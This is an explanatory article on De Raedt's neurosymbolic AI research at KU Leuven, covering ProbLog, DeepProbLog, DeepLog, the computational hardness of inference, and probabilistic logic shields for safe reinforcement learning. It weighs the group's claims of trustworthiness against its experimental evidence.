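# Luc De Raedt's neurosymbolic AI research at KU Leuven and its claim to trustworthiness

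## ProbLog, the Leuven group and its two European grants

Neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks with explicit symbolic reasoning, which in the work described here mostly means logic. A neural network learns from examples and is good at perception, such as recognising a handwritten digit. A logic program consists of facts and rules that a person can read, and a computer derives conclusions from them step by step. Researchers combine the two because they want a system that learns from data and reasons by stated rules. Many also expect such a system to be easier to interpret and verify than a neural network alone, which would give people better grounds for trusting it. Luc De Raedt, a computer scientist at KU Leuven in Belgium, and his colleagues have built several such systems.

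De Raedt took his doctorate at KU Leuven in 1991 and held the chair of machine learning at Freiburg from 1999 to 2006, according to his profile at ELLIIT, a Swedish research network. He now directs Leuven.AI, the university's AI institute, and belongs to the Declarative Languages and Artificial Intelligence group (DTAI). KU Leuven lists neurosymbolic AI, functional programming languages and the verification of machine-learned models among the group's subjects.

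De Raedt told Demers (2025), in *Interview with Luc De Raedt*, that he started out in a logic group but wanted to do machine learning, added probability later, and took up neural networks after a visitor arrived who was already combining them with logic. His work on probability belongs to statistical relational AI, which combines logic and probability to reason about objects and their relations under uncertainty. The lecture slides by De Raedt, Marra and colleagues, *How to make logics neurosymbolic*, are based on the idea that this older field and neurosymbolic AI share similar problems, so solutions carry over. Most of what the group has since built with neural networks builds on ProbLog, its probabilistic language.

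### One program, four possible worlds

ProbLog extends Prolog, an older language in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and then asks queries. In ProbLog a fact can carry a probability. The group's standard example is a burglar alarm:

```
0.3::burglary.
0.2::earthquake.
alarm :- burglary.
alarm :- earthquake.
```

The first two lines are probabilistic facts: a burglary happens with probability 0.3 and an earthquake with probability 0.2. The sign `:-` means "if", so the last two lines make the alarm sound when either event occurs. These rules have no uncertainty themselves. ProbLog treats probabilistic facts as independent, so a programmer who thinks that burglars take advantage of earthquakes has to add a rule for that dependence.

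A possible world assigns true or false to every probabilistic fact, so two facts give four worlds. The probability of a world is the product of p for each true fact and 1 − p for each false one, where p is the fact's probability.

| Burglary | Earthquake | Probability of the world | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 | yes |
| true | false | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 | yes |
| false | true | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 | yes |
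| false | false | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 | no |

The probability of a query is the sum of the probabilities of the worlds in which the rules make it true. For the alarm, that is 0.06 + 0.24 + 0.14 = 0.44. Specialists call this definition the distribution semantics, and De Raedt and colleagues credit Taisuke Sato and David Poole with the idea. It can also be used to calculate how likely a burglary is once the alarm has sounded. The worlds with a burglary have a total probability of 0.30 and those with an alarm 0.44, so the answer is 0.30 / 0.44, or about 0.68. If the programmer adds that Mary calls if the alarm sounds and she hears it, and that she hears it with probability 0.3, then Mary calls with probability 0.44 × 0.3 = 0.132.

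Listing worlds is tedious, but adding the probabilities of the proofs instead can give the wrong answer. Prolog finds two proofs that the alarm sounds, one from the burglary and one from the earthquake, and their probabilities add up to 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. This is 0.06 too high because both proofs hold in the world where both events happen, so the sum counts that world twice. The slides call this the disjoint sum problem.

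The solution is to rewrite the formula before putting numbers in. "Burglary or earthquake" is equivalent to "burglary, or else no burglary and an earthquake". The two cases in the second version can't both be true, so their probabilities can be added: 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44. This expression is called a circuit when it is drawn as a graph of additions and multiplications, with the probabilities of the facts as inputs.

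### Why exact inference is hard, and what compilation buys

A circuit is unnecessary with only two facts, but each additional fact doubles the number of worlds. Twenty facts give about a million worlds, and a hundred give about 10^30. Programs reach such sizes quickly because a rule with variables can apply to many objects. De Raedt and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts grades from each student's ability and each course's difficulty. With 1,000 students and 100 courses, a few lines and a few parameters expand into 101,100 random variables.

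A better algorithm is unlikely to remove the difficulty in general. If every fact has probability 1/2, all worlds have equal weight, and the probability of a query multiplied by the number of worlds is the number of worlds in which the query is true. A method that computed ProbLog probabilities quickly for every program could therefore also quickly count the solutions of any propositional formula. That counting problem is #P-complete, so it is at least as hard as deciding whether a formula has a solution at all, and computer scientists know of no fast general method even for that. The version with unequal weights is called weighted model counting. De Raedt told Demers that probabilistic inference is hard, "so you cannot really avoid that", and recommended building specific systems for specific cases.

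Knowledge compilation, the step that turns a logical formula into a circuit, moves most of the computation to the start but does not eliminate it. The compiler looks for a form in which the alternatives under each addition exclude one another and the parts under each multiplication share no facts. A single pass from the inputs to the output then yields the probability, in time proportional to the size of the circuit. Adding a flood, with probability 0.1, as a third cause of the alarm brings the number of worlds to eight, but the circuit grows by only one addition and one multiplication: 0.3 + 0.7 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.496. For some other formulas, the circuit grows exponentially, and De Raedt and colleagues mark the compilation step on their slides as "computationally expensive".

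The gain comes from reusing the circuit. Its shape depends on the rules and the query, while the probabilities are only inputs. If the chance of a burglary rises from 0.3 to 0.4, the earlier two-cause circuit gives 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52 without being recompiled. The same circuit also yields gradients, which measure how strongly the answer responds to each input. Here, raising the burglary probability by 0.1 raised the alarm probability by 0.08, a ratio of 0.8, because in a fifth of cases an earthquake would have set off the alarm anyway. Neural networks learn by following such gradients over many thousands of small steps, with new numbers at each step. A network can therefore supply the 0.3 in place of the programmer, which is the idea behind the neural predicate.

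### SYNTH, a grant for something else

That idea came out of a project with a different purpose. The European Research Council (ERC) awards Advanced Grants to established researchers, and De Raedt has won two. The first, SYNTH ("Synthesising Inductive Data Models"), began on 1 September 2016. It was worth €2,458,656, according to the project's page on Opendata, web and dolomites, a website that republishes the European Union's open data on research projects. SYNTH was due to end in August 2021 but ran until 28 February 2022, the end date in the Flemish research register researchportal.be.

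De Raedt wanted SYNTH to automate the job of the data scientist. Given a set of tables, the software would restructure the data, work out what could be learned from it, and fit suitable models with little supervision. His introduction to KU Leuven's *SYNTH Project* listed the techniques the team would need: relational learning, databases that can be queried for patterns, constraint programming, probabilistic programming and program synthesis. Neural networks appear neither in that list nor in the grant's objective as published by CORDIS, the EU's database of funded research.

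Much of the final report, in CORDIS's *Synthesising Inductive Data Models*, covers work that one would expect from this plan. The team built tools that complete spreadsheets automatically and developed methods that learn constraints from examples, with nurse rostering as one application. Under the ProbLog heading, the report describes the integration of neural networks as "most surprising, and unplanned". This work led to DeepProbLog, the group's first neurosymbolic system, which the report treats as an advance in combining learning with reasoning. The public benefit it claims for SYNTH as a whole is to "democratise data science", and trustworthy AI was not part of the case for funding at the start or the end of the project.

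### The DeepLog grant

De Raedt's second grant, an Advanced Grant, funds "Deep Probabilistic Logics", or DeepLog. The European Research Council (2024) listed the project among the winners of its 2023 call in April 2024, and researchportal.be's *Luc De Raedt* dates the ERC funding from 1 November 2024. Advanced Grants run for five years and are usually worth up to €2.5 million (KU Leuven, 2024), so the DeepLog grant should last until the autumn of 2029.

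In the objective published in CORDIS's *Foundations of neurosymbolic AI for learning and reasoning*, De Raedt mostly criticizes the state of the field, then sets out a plan to fix it. He writes that researchers understand little of the principles behind neurosymbolic AI, that no widely used tools exist, and that too much effort goes into seeing which system from the "alphabet-soup" wins on the latest benchmark. His slogan is "NeuroSymbolic AI = Neural + Probabilistic + Logical AI". Probability is the contentious term, since many neurosymbolic systems do without it and use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. De Raedt includes it because he sees logic and probability as the two main paradigms for reasoning, and neural networks as the paradigm for learning. He also expects to reuse much of statistical relational AI.

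De Raedt's promised results are fairly abstract. He wants to identify a set of primitives that mix logical, probabilistic and neural representations, define a common semantics for them using networks that contain both logic circuits and neural networks, and show how to learn and infer with the result. He also promises open-source software in which other people's systems can be recast, and the group's DeepLog framework is meant to provide this. The objective does not contain the words "trust", "safety" or "interpretability".

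Concerns about trustworthiness are more visible in the work the grant has funded. Of the ten publications CORDIS lists for *Deep Probabilistic Logics*, one deals with bias in data, one with explanations, and one with shields, which are components that block an agent's unsafe actions or make them less likely. Most of the rest concern faster circuits and richer models. Trustworthiness therefore seems to be an application of this research rather than what the ERC agreed to fund.

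### Who claims what about trust

De Raedt made his broadest statement on trustworthiness before the grant. In WASP's *Meet Luc De Raedt* (2023), a portrait by the Swedish research programme that funds his guest professorship at Örebro, he called the search for integrated learning and reasoning "central to trustworthy AI", arguing that an AI system that cannot reason cannot justify or explain its results. This argument, if correct, makes reasoning necessary for trust, but it does not show that adding a logic program to a neural network is sufficient.

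Derkinderen, Manhaeve and colleagues (2025) open *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* similarly, attributing the recent interest in neurosymbolic AI to "the attention for trustworthy AI" and writing that the field promises better interpretability, robustness and data-efficiency. Their experiments compare different logics, different places to put the logic, and running times on different hardware, so they provide evidence about generality and speed rather than those promised benefits.

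They do make one narrower claim that follows from the design alone. In the alarm example, suppose one network detects burglars in a video feed and another processes readings from a seismic sensor. With logic in the architecture, the program computes the alarm from those two outputs through the rules, so its prediction cannot contradict the rules. With logic in the loss, a third network predicts the alarm directly, and the rules are used only during training, to penalise it when its output disagrees with the other two. Derkinderen and colleagues point out that nothing in this second design guarantees that the trained networks will agree.

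In a September 2025 interview, De Raedt told Demers that one can put constraints on the learning process and then know that they will be satisfied, and that this "already gives you some trust". Taken literally, his claim about constraints is true of the first design and false of the second, according to a paper on which he is a senior author. He was otherwise careful, saying that a proof can serve as part of an explanation but does not let him look deep inside the neural network, and that satisfied constraints are "not a full explanation".

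The boldest wording comes from the funding proposal for NeSySCALE, a Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowship (an EU grant for a postdoctoral researcher) from the 2025 call. The fellow joins DTAI under Giuseppe Marra and De Raedt. The project text in CORDIS's *Beyond the black box* describes models that are "both powerful and interpretable". In its example of monitoring hospital patients for sepsis, a network would turn raw medical data into probabilistic observations and a logic program would reason from them, "making predictions transparent and explainable". The project is meant to enable trustworthy AI in domains where ordinary neural networks are currently unsuitable.

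The technical plan behind these aims is more modest. It proposes to reduce the amount of computation needed for weighted model counting, which it identifies as the obstacle, by using a search method that approximates the count and formally guarantees a limit on how far the computed probability can be from the exact one. For the alarm program, with inputs of 0.3 and 0.2, this would ensure an answer close to 0.44. The answer would still be close to 0.44 if the network should have put the chance of a burglary at 0.9.

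De Raedt has lately sounded more cautious in public than the people who write about him. After his keynote at IJCAI, a large AI conference, in August 2025, WASP (2025) wrote, in its own words rather than his, that neurosymbolic AI "promises explainable, trustworthy, and safe systems". At the same conference he warned Demers that people might come to see the approach as a universal solution and be disappointed. In April 2026 he said in *WASF 2026 explores the foundations of neurosymbolic AI*, WASP's account of a forum he had helped to organise, that the field still needs theories that establish the limits of its current techniques. He counted among the most urgent open questions how to formalise the integration so that the resulting systems are modular and interpretable and give their designers a guarantee of how they will behave.

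## Neural predicates and the systems built on them

A neural predicate is a logic-program fact whose probability is the output of a neural network. *DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) introduced it as an extension of ProbLog that changes the language very little. ProbLog requires a number between 0 and 1 for each probabilistic fact. The rules, possible worlds and circuits stay the same whether a programmer typed in that number or a network computed it from an image.

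The standard task is to add handwritten digits. The system receives two images from MNIST, a widely used collection of such digits, and has to give their sum. KU Leuven's *DeepProbLog*, the group's short online overview, does this in two lines, shown here with longer variable names:

```
nn(classifier, [Image], Digit, [0..9]) :: digit(Image, Digit).
addition(A, B, Sum) :- digit(A, X), digit(B, Y), Sum is X + Y.
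```

The first line is the neural predicate. It passes an image to a classifier, which returns ten probabilities, one for each digit, that add up to 1. The program treats the digits as mutually exclusive, so an image can't be both a 3 and an 8 in the same possible world. The second line is an ordinary rule: if image A shows X and image B shows Y, their sum is X + Y.

### Learning digits from sums

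Suppose the classifier gives image A a probability of 0.9 of being a 3 and 0.1 of being an 8, and gives image B 0.8 for a 5 and 0.2 for a 6. Four worlds are then possible:

| Image A | Image B | Probability | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 8 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | 9 |
| 8 | 5 | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | 13 |
| 8 | 6 | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | 14 |

The program predicts a sum of 8 with probability 0.72. If several pairs of digits gave the same sum, it would add their probabilities.

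Each training example consists of two images and their sum, without labels for the individual digits. If the sum is 8, training should raise the probability of 8 above 0.72, and the circuit provides the gradients for doing so. If a3 is the probability that A is a 3, b5 the probability that B is a 5, and so on, then the probability of a sum of 8 is a3 × b5 + a2 × b6 + a8 × b0, plus six more products of this kind. Its gradient is b5, or 0.8, with respect to a3 and b0, or zero, with respect to a8. Since A's ten probabilities must add up to 1, training should move probability from "A is an 8" to "A is a 3", and likewise from "B is a 6" to "B is a 5". Backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, uses these gradients to adjust the classifier's internal weights.

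The same procedure can correct a misreading. If the example were labelled 9, the only reading with any probability would be a 3 and a 6, so training would push B away from 5 and towards 6.

Seibt, De Raedt and Marra (2026) prove in *EM-NeSy* that the gradient is exactly the one that would arise if the program first worked out how likely each digit is, given the known sum, and then used those probabilities as labels for the classifier. In the example, a sum of 8 leaves only a 3 and a 5, so the inferred labels are certain. The labels are much less certain at the start of training, when the classifier assigns all digits about equal probability and a sum of 8 rules out only a 9. Sums of 0 and 18 are each possible with only one pair of digits, so those examples provide exact digit labels from the beginning.

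### The experiments of 2018

Manhaeve and colleagues compared their DeepProbLog program with a convolutional network that took both images together and chose among the 19 possible sums. DeepProbLog reached a higher score after a few thousand training steps and converged much faster. A second network that processed the two images separately did better than the first but was still slower and less accurate than DeepProbLog. They also trained DeepProbLog on single digits and tested it on three-digit numbers, which required only a small change to the program. Its accuracy fell somewhat because misreadings added up, but the convolutional network did not generalise to longer numbers at all.

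In other experiments, the researchers wrote programs with gaps for neural networks to fill. One program sorted lists by bubble sort, which repeatedly compares neighbouring numbers, and the network had to learn when to swap them. After training on lists of four numbers, DeepProbLog sorted lists of 64 with 100% accuracy, against 20.65% for Differentiable Forth, an earlier system that also fills gaps in programs. Both systems scored roughly 96% on arithmetic problems written in English.

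The last experiment used probability for more than linking the network to the rules. Players toss a coin, represented by an MNIST digit (even for heads, odd for tails), and draw a ball from each of two urns. The system had to learn the game from its outcomes. After five passes through 256 games, it predicted all 64 test games correctly. It had also learned to recognise heads and tails and the balls' colours, and had estimated the coin's bias and the mix of balls in each urn.

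In 2018 Manhaeve and colleagues showed that a network can learn from gradients that pass through a logic program. The tasks were small, though, and in some of them the program already contained most of the solution. In the sorting experiment, for example, the network learned only a single comparison.

### What the architecture guarantees

The addition program has logic in its architecture, so its predictions, like those of the alarm program, cannot contradict the rules. If the logic were in the loss instead, a network would predict the sum directly, with no guarantee that its predictions follow the rules. Dickens, Pryor and colleagues (2024), who work outside Leuven, draw the same distinction in *A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems*.

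Derkinderen and colleagues call the architecture's guarantee hard but "conditioned on the neural network's predictions". For example, if the classifier reads a 5 correctly but is certain that a 3 is an 8, the program adds 8 and 5 and answers 13, although the true sum is 8.

Logic in the loss adds no time to prediction, because only the network runs after training. With logic in the architecture, the system has to evaluate a circuit for every query.

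### The DeepLog system

It used to be hard to tell how much such design choices matter, because neurosymbolic systems tend to differ in several ways at once. DeepLog, which Derkinderen and colleagues described in 2025, lets researchers change one choice and keep the rest. It is an intermediate language between the languages people write models in, such as DeepProbLog, and the circuits a computer evaluates. A model first becomes a formula about specific objects, without variables. Each part of the formula has a label that specifies which operations combine its values and what kind of value it takes, such as true or false, a probability or a fuzzy degree of truth. The system then turns the formula into a circuit. Researchers can switch to a different logic by replacing the labels, which takes a few lines of code.

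In the alarm program, a burglary has a probability of 0.3 and an earthquake 0.2. Boolean logic can't use these values because it accepts only true and false as inputs. Probabilistic logic gives 0.44 for "burglary or earthquake", as before. Fuzzy logic has several versions of "or". Gödel logic takes the larger value, 0.3. Łukasiewicz logic adds the values up to a maximum of 1, which gives 0.5. Product logic computes 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.44, which matches the probability only because the two events are independent. For "burglary or burglary" it would give 0.51, although the probability is still 0.3. Fuzzy logic is faster than probabilistic logic, however, because it applies its operations to the formula as it stands and can skip knowledge compilation.

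Derkinderen and colleagues ran each variant ten times. These are the median percentages of correct sums:

| Digits per number | Probabilistic logic in the architecture | Probabilistic logic in the loss | Network without rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.90 | 97.26 | 97.46 |
| 2 | 95.64 | 83.66 | 79.36 |
| 3 | 94.21 | 1.86 | 1.02 |
| 4 | 91.76 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

The best variant with logic in the loss got 1.00% of the four-digit sums right. The second task was visual Sudoku, in which the system classifies a 4×4 grid of handwritten digits as valid or invalid. The system with probabilistic logic in its architecture reached an average precision of 99.71%, a measure of how well a system ranks valid grids above invalid ones. The network without rules scored 52.71%, and the variants with logic in the loss scored between about 51% and 58%. Swapping all the 1s and 2s in a valid grid leaves it valid,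 so even a perfect score would not show that the classifier identifies the digits correctly.

Accuracy also depended on which logic was built into the architecture. With Łukasiewicz logic, the system got only 0.90% of single-digit sums right. In that logic, "and" yields zero unless its two inputs add up to more than 1, and an untrained classifier gives each digit a probability of about 0.1. The output and the gradient are therefore both zero, so the network cannot learn. Product logic avoided this problem and matched probabilistic logic on four-digit sums, at 91.72%.

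Most of the remaining errors in the best variant are misread digits. The rule adds no errors, but it can't correct the classifier's. The 97.90% score on single-digit sums means the classifier reads a pair of images correctly about 98% of the time. Two four-digit numbers contain four such pairs, and 0.979 to the fourth power is about 0.92, close to the 91.76% in the table.

A network without rules has a much harder task because it must learn addition as well as perception, and two four-digit numbers have 19,999 possible sums. The researchers wrote the rules of addition and Sudoku into the other systems by hand. Their comparison therefore measures how much complete and correct rules help, and provides little evidence about tasks for which nobody can write such rules. Even for addition, a programmer with labelled digits could train an ordinary classifier and add up its answers with a line of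 code. The neurosymbolic system is useful when the sums are labelled but the digits are not. Derkinderen and colleagues present the results as a demonstration of their software rather than as definite answers about which design is best.

### The cost of exact reasoning

DeepLog is far faster than the original DeepProbLog. Derkinderen and colleagues measured the average time per addition query, in milliseconds:

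| Digits per number | DeepProbLog, ordinary processor | DeepLog, ordinary processor | DeepLog, graphics processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35.2 | 0.0413 | 0.00152 |
| 3 | 132 | 2.43 | 0.152 |
| 4 | not reported | 196 | 54.0 |

On a graphics processor, the speedup is about 23,000-fold for two digits and 870-fold for three. Some of it comes from processing many examples at once, which DeepProbLog did not do. The times exclude knowledge compilation, on the grounds that it needs to happen only once. They still grow steeply with the number of digits, by a factor of 100 from two to three and about 355 from three to four.

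DeepLog evaluates its circuits with KLay, a software library from Maene, Derkinderen and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2024). Graphics processors are fast when they can do many identical operations in parallel, but a circuit is an irregular graph in which each addition or multiplication depends on a few others. KLay sorts these operations into layers. Each contains only additions or only multiplications and depends only on the results of the previous layer, so the processor can compute a whole layer at once. KLay also merges duplicate parts of the circuit.

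One benchmark for KLay requires the system to find an easy route across a 12×12 map from the game Warcraft. The circuit for this task has more than a million nodes. Computing its output and gradients for 128 examples took 11.5 seconds on an ordinary processor working one node at a time, and 1.59 milliseconds with KLay on a graphics processor. KLay also cut the time for one pass through the training data for two-digit addition in DeepProbLog from 323 seconds to 1.25 seconds.

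The circuits still grow quickly with the size of the problem. KLay's circuit for addition has 776 nodes for one-digit numbers, 12,660 for two digits and 1,015,867 for three. Rewriting the program can help more than faster hardware. If the rules add column by column and carry, the circuit repeats one small calculation and stays compact. Derkinderen and colleagues found that the time per batch then rose only from 5.15 milliseconds for one digit to 6.06 for ten, with 85% of the ten-digit sums correct. But they caution that many problems have no such shortcut, and where one exists, someone has to notice it.

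There are also mathematical reasons to expect the difficulty to persist. In *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Neurosymbolic Learning*, Maene, Derkinderen and De Raedt (2024) ask whether training might be easier than computing probabilities, since it only needs gradients. They show that the gradient for a fact is the probability of the query if the fact is true minus its probability if the fact is false. For the burglary in the alarm program this is 1 − 0.2, which matches the ratio of 0.8 found earlier. Both terms are query probabilities, so computing exact gradients is in general as hard as computing the probabilities themselves, which is #P-complete. Even an estimate that is very likely to fall within a fixed percentage of the true gradient is NP-hard to compute, so a fast general method almost certainly doesn't exist.

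In the same paper, Maene and colleagues found that sampling can estimate gradients well later in training. A simple version of this method draws possible worlds at random, using the network's probabilities, and checks in which of them the query is true. With an untrained network and four-digit numbers, hardly any random world has the right sum, so the estimate is useless. After about 700 training steps, the network was confident enough for the sampled gradients to be close to the exact ones. Those 700 steps used exact inference, however, and Maene and colleagues prove that for large formulas the network may have to be right about nearly every fact before sampling becomes reliable, by which point most of the learning would be over.

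They also tested the fast approximations that other researchers use. On 33 formulas that exact methods handle easily, none consistently found probabilities that made the formula likely to be true. The formulas came from a competition between counting programs, and the researchers acknowledge that results might differ on real neurosymbolic tasks.

Seibt and colleagues have since made approximation easier to try. In their method, the program infers probabilities for the digits from the known sum, and training then follows gradients through the classifier alone. The inference software no longer has to supply gradients, so any existing inference tool can be used, including those that sample. This helps where compilation is, in their words, "prohibitively expensive", although inferring the exact probabilities remains as hard as before.

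Two other Leuven systems change the language itself. *DeepStochLog* (Winters, Marra and colleagues, 2021) attaches probabilities to the rules of a grammar and adds up the probabilities of derivations instead of possible worlds, which scales much better. *DeepGraphLog for Layered Neurosymbolic AI* (Kikaj, Marra and colleagues, 2025) lets a network take logical facts as input, so neural and logical steps can alternate in any order. In the paper's example, a network uses facts about which blocks a block touches to decide whether it can move, where ProbLog would need a written rule. This makes the language more flexible, but a person can no longer read that step of the reasoning.

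### Software and larger applications

In 2025, Derkinderen and colleagues promised to release the DeepLog software by the time their paper was accepted, and asked interested readers to contact them until then. The code for DeepProbLog and KLay is already public.

Most of the Leuven experiments use digits, puzzles and other benchmarks. In the KLay paper, Maene and colleagues cite a more practical case, an extension of DeepStochLog that turns text into valid database queries. Researchers elsewhere have gone further towards practical uses. In the 2026 version of their paper, Dickens and colleagues test their system NeuPSL on seven datasets, with tasks including object detection for self-driving cars and question answering. They also point to other groups' work on recommendation and on recognising human activities. NeuPSL uses a different logic from ProbLog, so its results are evidence for neurosymbolic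 AI in general, not for the circuits developed in Leuven.

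## Safety rules as programs, and what can be verified

A wrong answer to a sum or a Sudoku puzzle does no harm, but software that acts on its own can cause damage while it is still learning. In reinforcement learning, such software, called an agent, tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts its policy, which gives each action a probability in each situation. Its choices are close to random at the start of training.

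A shield checks an agent's actions against safety rules before the agent carries them out, to limit damage. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) review the established kind, which can make safety provable, in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Such a shield rejects any action that breaks the rules, so it must classify every action as safe or unsafe, and it usually also needs a model of the environment. Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023) considered this unrealistic in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, because sensors are noisy and safety is a matter of degree. Their shield is a ProbLog program that makes unsafe actions less likely instead of forbidding them.

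### A shield in four lines

Here is a shortened version of their example, a car that may have an obstacle in front of it:

```
0.5::act(accelerate); 0.5::act(brake).
0.8::obstacle(front).
0.9::crash :- obstacle(front), act(accelerate).
safe :- not(crash).
```

The first line is the policy, and the semicolon means that the car takes exactly one of the two actions. The second line is the sensor reading. In the real system, neural networks supply the numbers in both lines through neural predicates. The third line is the rule that accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash nine times out of ten.

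Accelerating therefore leads to a crash with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and is safe with probability 0.28. Braking is always safe. The safety of the policy as a whole is the average over its actions, 0.5 × 0.28 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.64. The shield then recalculates the probability of each action:

new probability = old probability × safety of the action ÷ safety of the policy

This gives accelerating a probability of 0.5 × 0.28 / 0.64, or about 0.22, which leaves 0.78 for braking. The safety of the new policy is 0.22 × 0.28 + 0.78 × 1, or about 0.84. The new probabilities come from the same kind of calculation as the chance of a burglary once the alarm had sounded, except that the program now computes how likely each action is if the outcome is safe.

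Yang and colleagues prove that the new policy is always at least as safe as the old one, as measured by the program. The proof takes a few lines of algebra, which also show that the gain in safety equals the variance of the actions' safety divided by the safety of the old policy. In the example that is 0.1296 / 0.64, or about 0.20. If braking on ice were as dangerous as accelerating, the variance would be zero and the shield would change nothing.

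A car that is "at least as safe" with a shield as without one can still be quite dangerous. The shielded car accelerates towards a likely obstacle more than a fifth of the time. Its probability of making ten such decisions in a row without a crash would be 0.18, compared with 0.01 for the unshielded car.

For this reason, Yang and colleagues combine the shield, which builds logic into the architecture, with a penalty that builds logic into the loss. The penalty applies during training whenever the shielded policy is less than fully safe. Without it, the agent could learn to favour risky actions that bring high rewards.

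### Results in three games

Yang and colleagues tested the method in three simple games. In Stars, the agent collects stars and avoids fires. In Pacman, the fires move, and in Car Racing, the agent has to stay off the grass. They ran two versions of each game, with five random seeds and 600,000 training steps per run. With noisy sensors, they report 51.3% fewer violations than for an unshielded agent and 24.5% fewer than for an agent with a rejecting shield. With perfect sensors, the reductions were 50.2% and 25.7%. The agent's rewards were similar or slightly higher.

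The averages hide large differences between the games. These are the violations over the whole of training with noisy sensors, on a scale that the researchers set separately for each version:

| Game | No shield | Rejecting shield | Probabilistic shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stars, reliable moves | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Stars, unreliable moves | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Pacman, one ghost | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
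| Pacman, two ghosts | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Car Racing, smoother track | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Car Racing, curlier track | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.17 |

In Pacman with two ghosts, 0.59 corresponds to almost 9,000 violations. Nearly three-quarters of the advantage over the rejecting shield comes from Car Racing, where the rules were incomplete. Under these rules, a car ends up on the grass if it accelerates or steers left while there is grass only on its left, and likewise on the right. The rules leave out speed, although a fast car keeps sliding. The agent with the rejecting shield had to treat the rules as always correct, and it left the track more often than the unshielded agent even with perfect sensors. Car Racing was also the only game in which the penalty alone prevented more violations than the probabilistic shield alone.

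The experiments were a mild test of perception, because the sensors were neural networks that Yang and colleagues had pretrained to more than 99% accuracy. The results with noisy and perfect sensors hardly differ.

A further limit is that the shield looks only a step or two ahead. A programmer can add rules about later steps, but the circuit then grows quickly, as Yang and colleagues found in Pacman:

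| Steps ahead | Sensor readings | Circuit size (nodes) | Evaluation time (seconds) | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 116 | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 12 | 1,073 | 0.08 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 24 | 8,246 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 40 | 373,676 | 27.39 | not reported |

Looking further ahead clearly helps, but at four steps the researchers only compiled and timed the circuit and gave no training results.

### Shielding whole manoeuvres

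*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, November 2026), co-authored by De Raedt and Marra, proposes a way around this growth. The agent chooses between whole manoeuvres, such as driving to the next junction, and the shield reweights the manoeuvres by the same formula as before. A manoeuvre is safe if every step in it is safe. If five steps are each safe with probability 0.95, the manoeuvre is safe with probability 0.77, but a step-level shield would evaluate only the 0.95 for each step.

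Calculating this in advance would require a model of how the environment responds. Ascari and colleagues instead have the agent learn it from experience, using a second neural network called a safety critic. After each step, the ordinary shield calculates only the safety of that step, say 0.95, so its circuit never has to cover more than one step. If the critic then estimates 0.8 for the rest of the manoeuvre, training moves its estimate from before the step towards 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76.

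They prove that if every manoeuvre ends within some fixed number of steps, this relation has exactly one solution and repeating the calculation reaches it. The proof assumes exact averages over all possible outcomes, but the critic learns from a sample of outcomes, and the theorem doesn't limit the critic's errors.

The tests took place in LogiCity, a simulated city laid out on a grid, with ten seeds and 500,000 steps per run. The agent could drive to the next junction in any of four directions. About half the episodes took place at school time, when pedestrians blocked the shortest route. On the smaller map, the agent was also forced, with probability 0.3, to repeat its previous action, so braking late could fail. On that map, option shielding reduced violations by 75% compared with step-level shielding when the critic learned alongside the policy, and by 98% when the researchers had trained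 the critic beforehand. The 75% is probably the fairer figure, because a critic has to learn from completed manoeuvres, including unsafe ones. The near-zero count after pretraining presumably excludes the unsafe manoeuvres used to train the critic.

On the larger map, the route that avoided both the pedestrians and a military zone was a long detour. Agents with a step-level shield committed few violations but never learned to reach the goal, so the two kinds of shield can't be compared there. Option shielding with a critic trained alongside the agent reduced violations by 87% compared with an unshielded agent that used the same manoeuvres.

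Ascari and colleagues assume correct rules, noise-free sensors and predefined manoeuvres. Their experiments show that a shield can handle longer horizons, but they do not test what happens when perception fails, because the agent receives its coordinates and the school-time signal directly. The researchers name a more realistic driving simulator as a next step.

### The same guarantee for different rules

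In *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Chatterji and Acar of the University of Amsterdam extended the method to groups of agents. Each agent has its own shield, and the computation required grows only in proportion to the number of agents. Chatterji and Acar use "safety" to mean obeying any rule, including social norms such as cooperation.

Chatterji and Acar compared two shields in one of their games, where two agents move around a grid and can either harvest plants alone for a small reward or hunt a stag together for a large one. Hunting alone brings a penalty. The weak shield promotes cooperation only when both agents are near a stag, while the strong one promotes it everywhere. The agents caught an average of 0.09 stags per episode without a shield, 12.8 with the weak shield and 77.3 with the strong one. Yet the safety scores of the two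 shielded pairs were almost the same, at 0.96 and 0.95, because each score measures how well the agents followed their own shield's rules, not whether those rules were good.

Cooperation also spread to agents without shields when they shared parts of a neural network with shielded ones. In a game where cooperating wasn't beneficial, this lowered the group's reward. Chatterji and Acar say the main limits of the approach include its dependence on rules written by experts and the computation that inference requires in larger environments.

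### Three meanings of "verifiable"

Calling a shielded agent verifiable can mean that people can inspect its rules, that its output satisfies those rules given the networks' estimates, or that the whole system is provably safe in the world. These claims require very different evidence.

A safety program can be inspected without proving a theorem about it. Anyone who reads the Car Racing program can see that it doesn't include speed. The researchers knew about this gap, and their results show the harm it did. Inspection can reveal such omissions before an agent is trained, but only to a reader who knows what the program should include.

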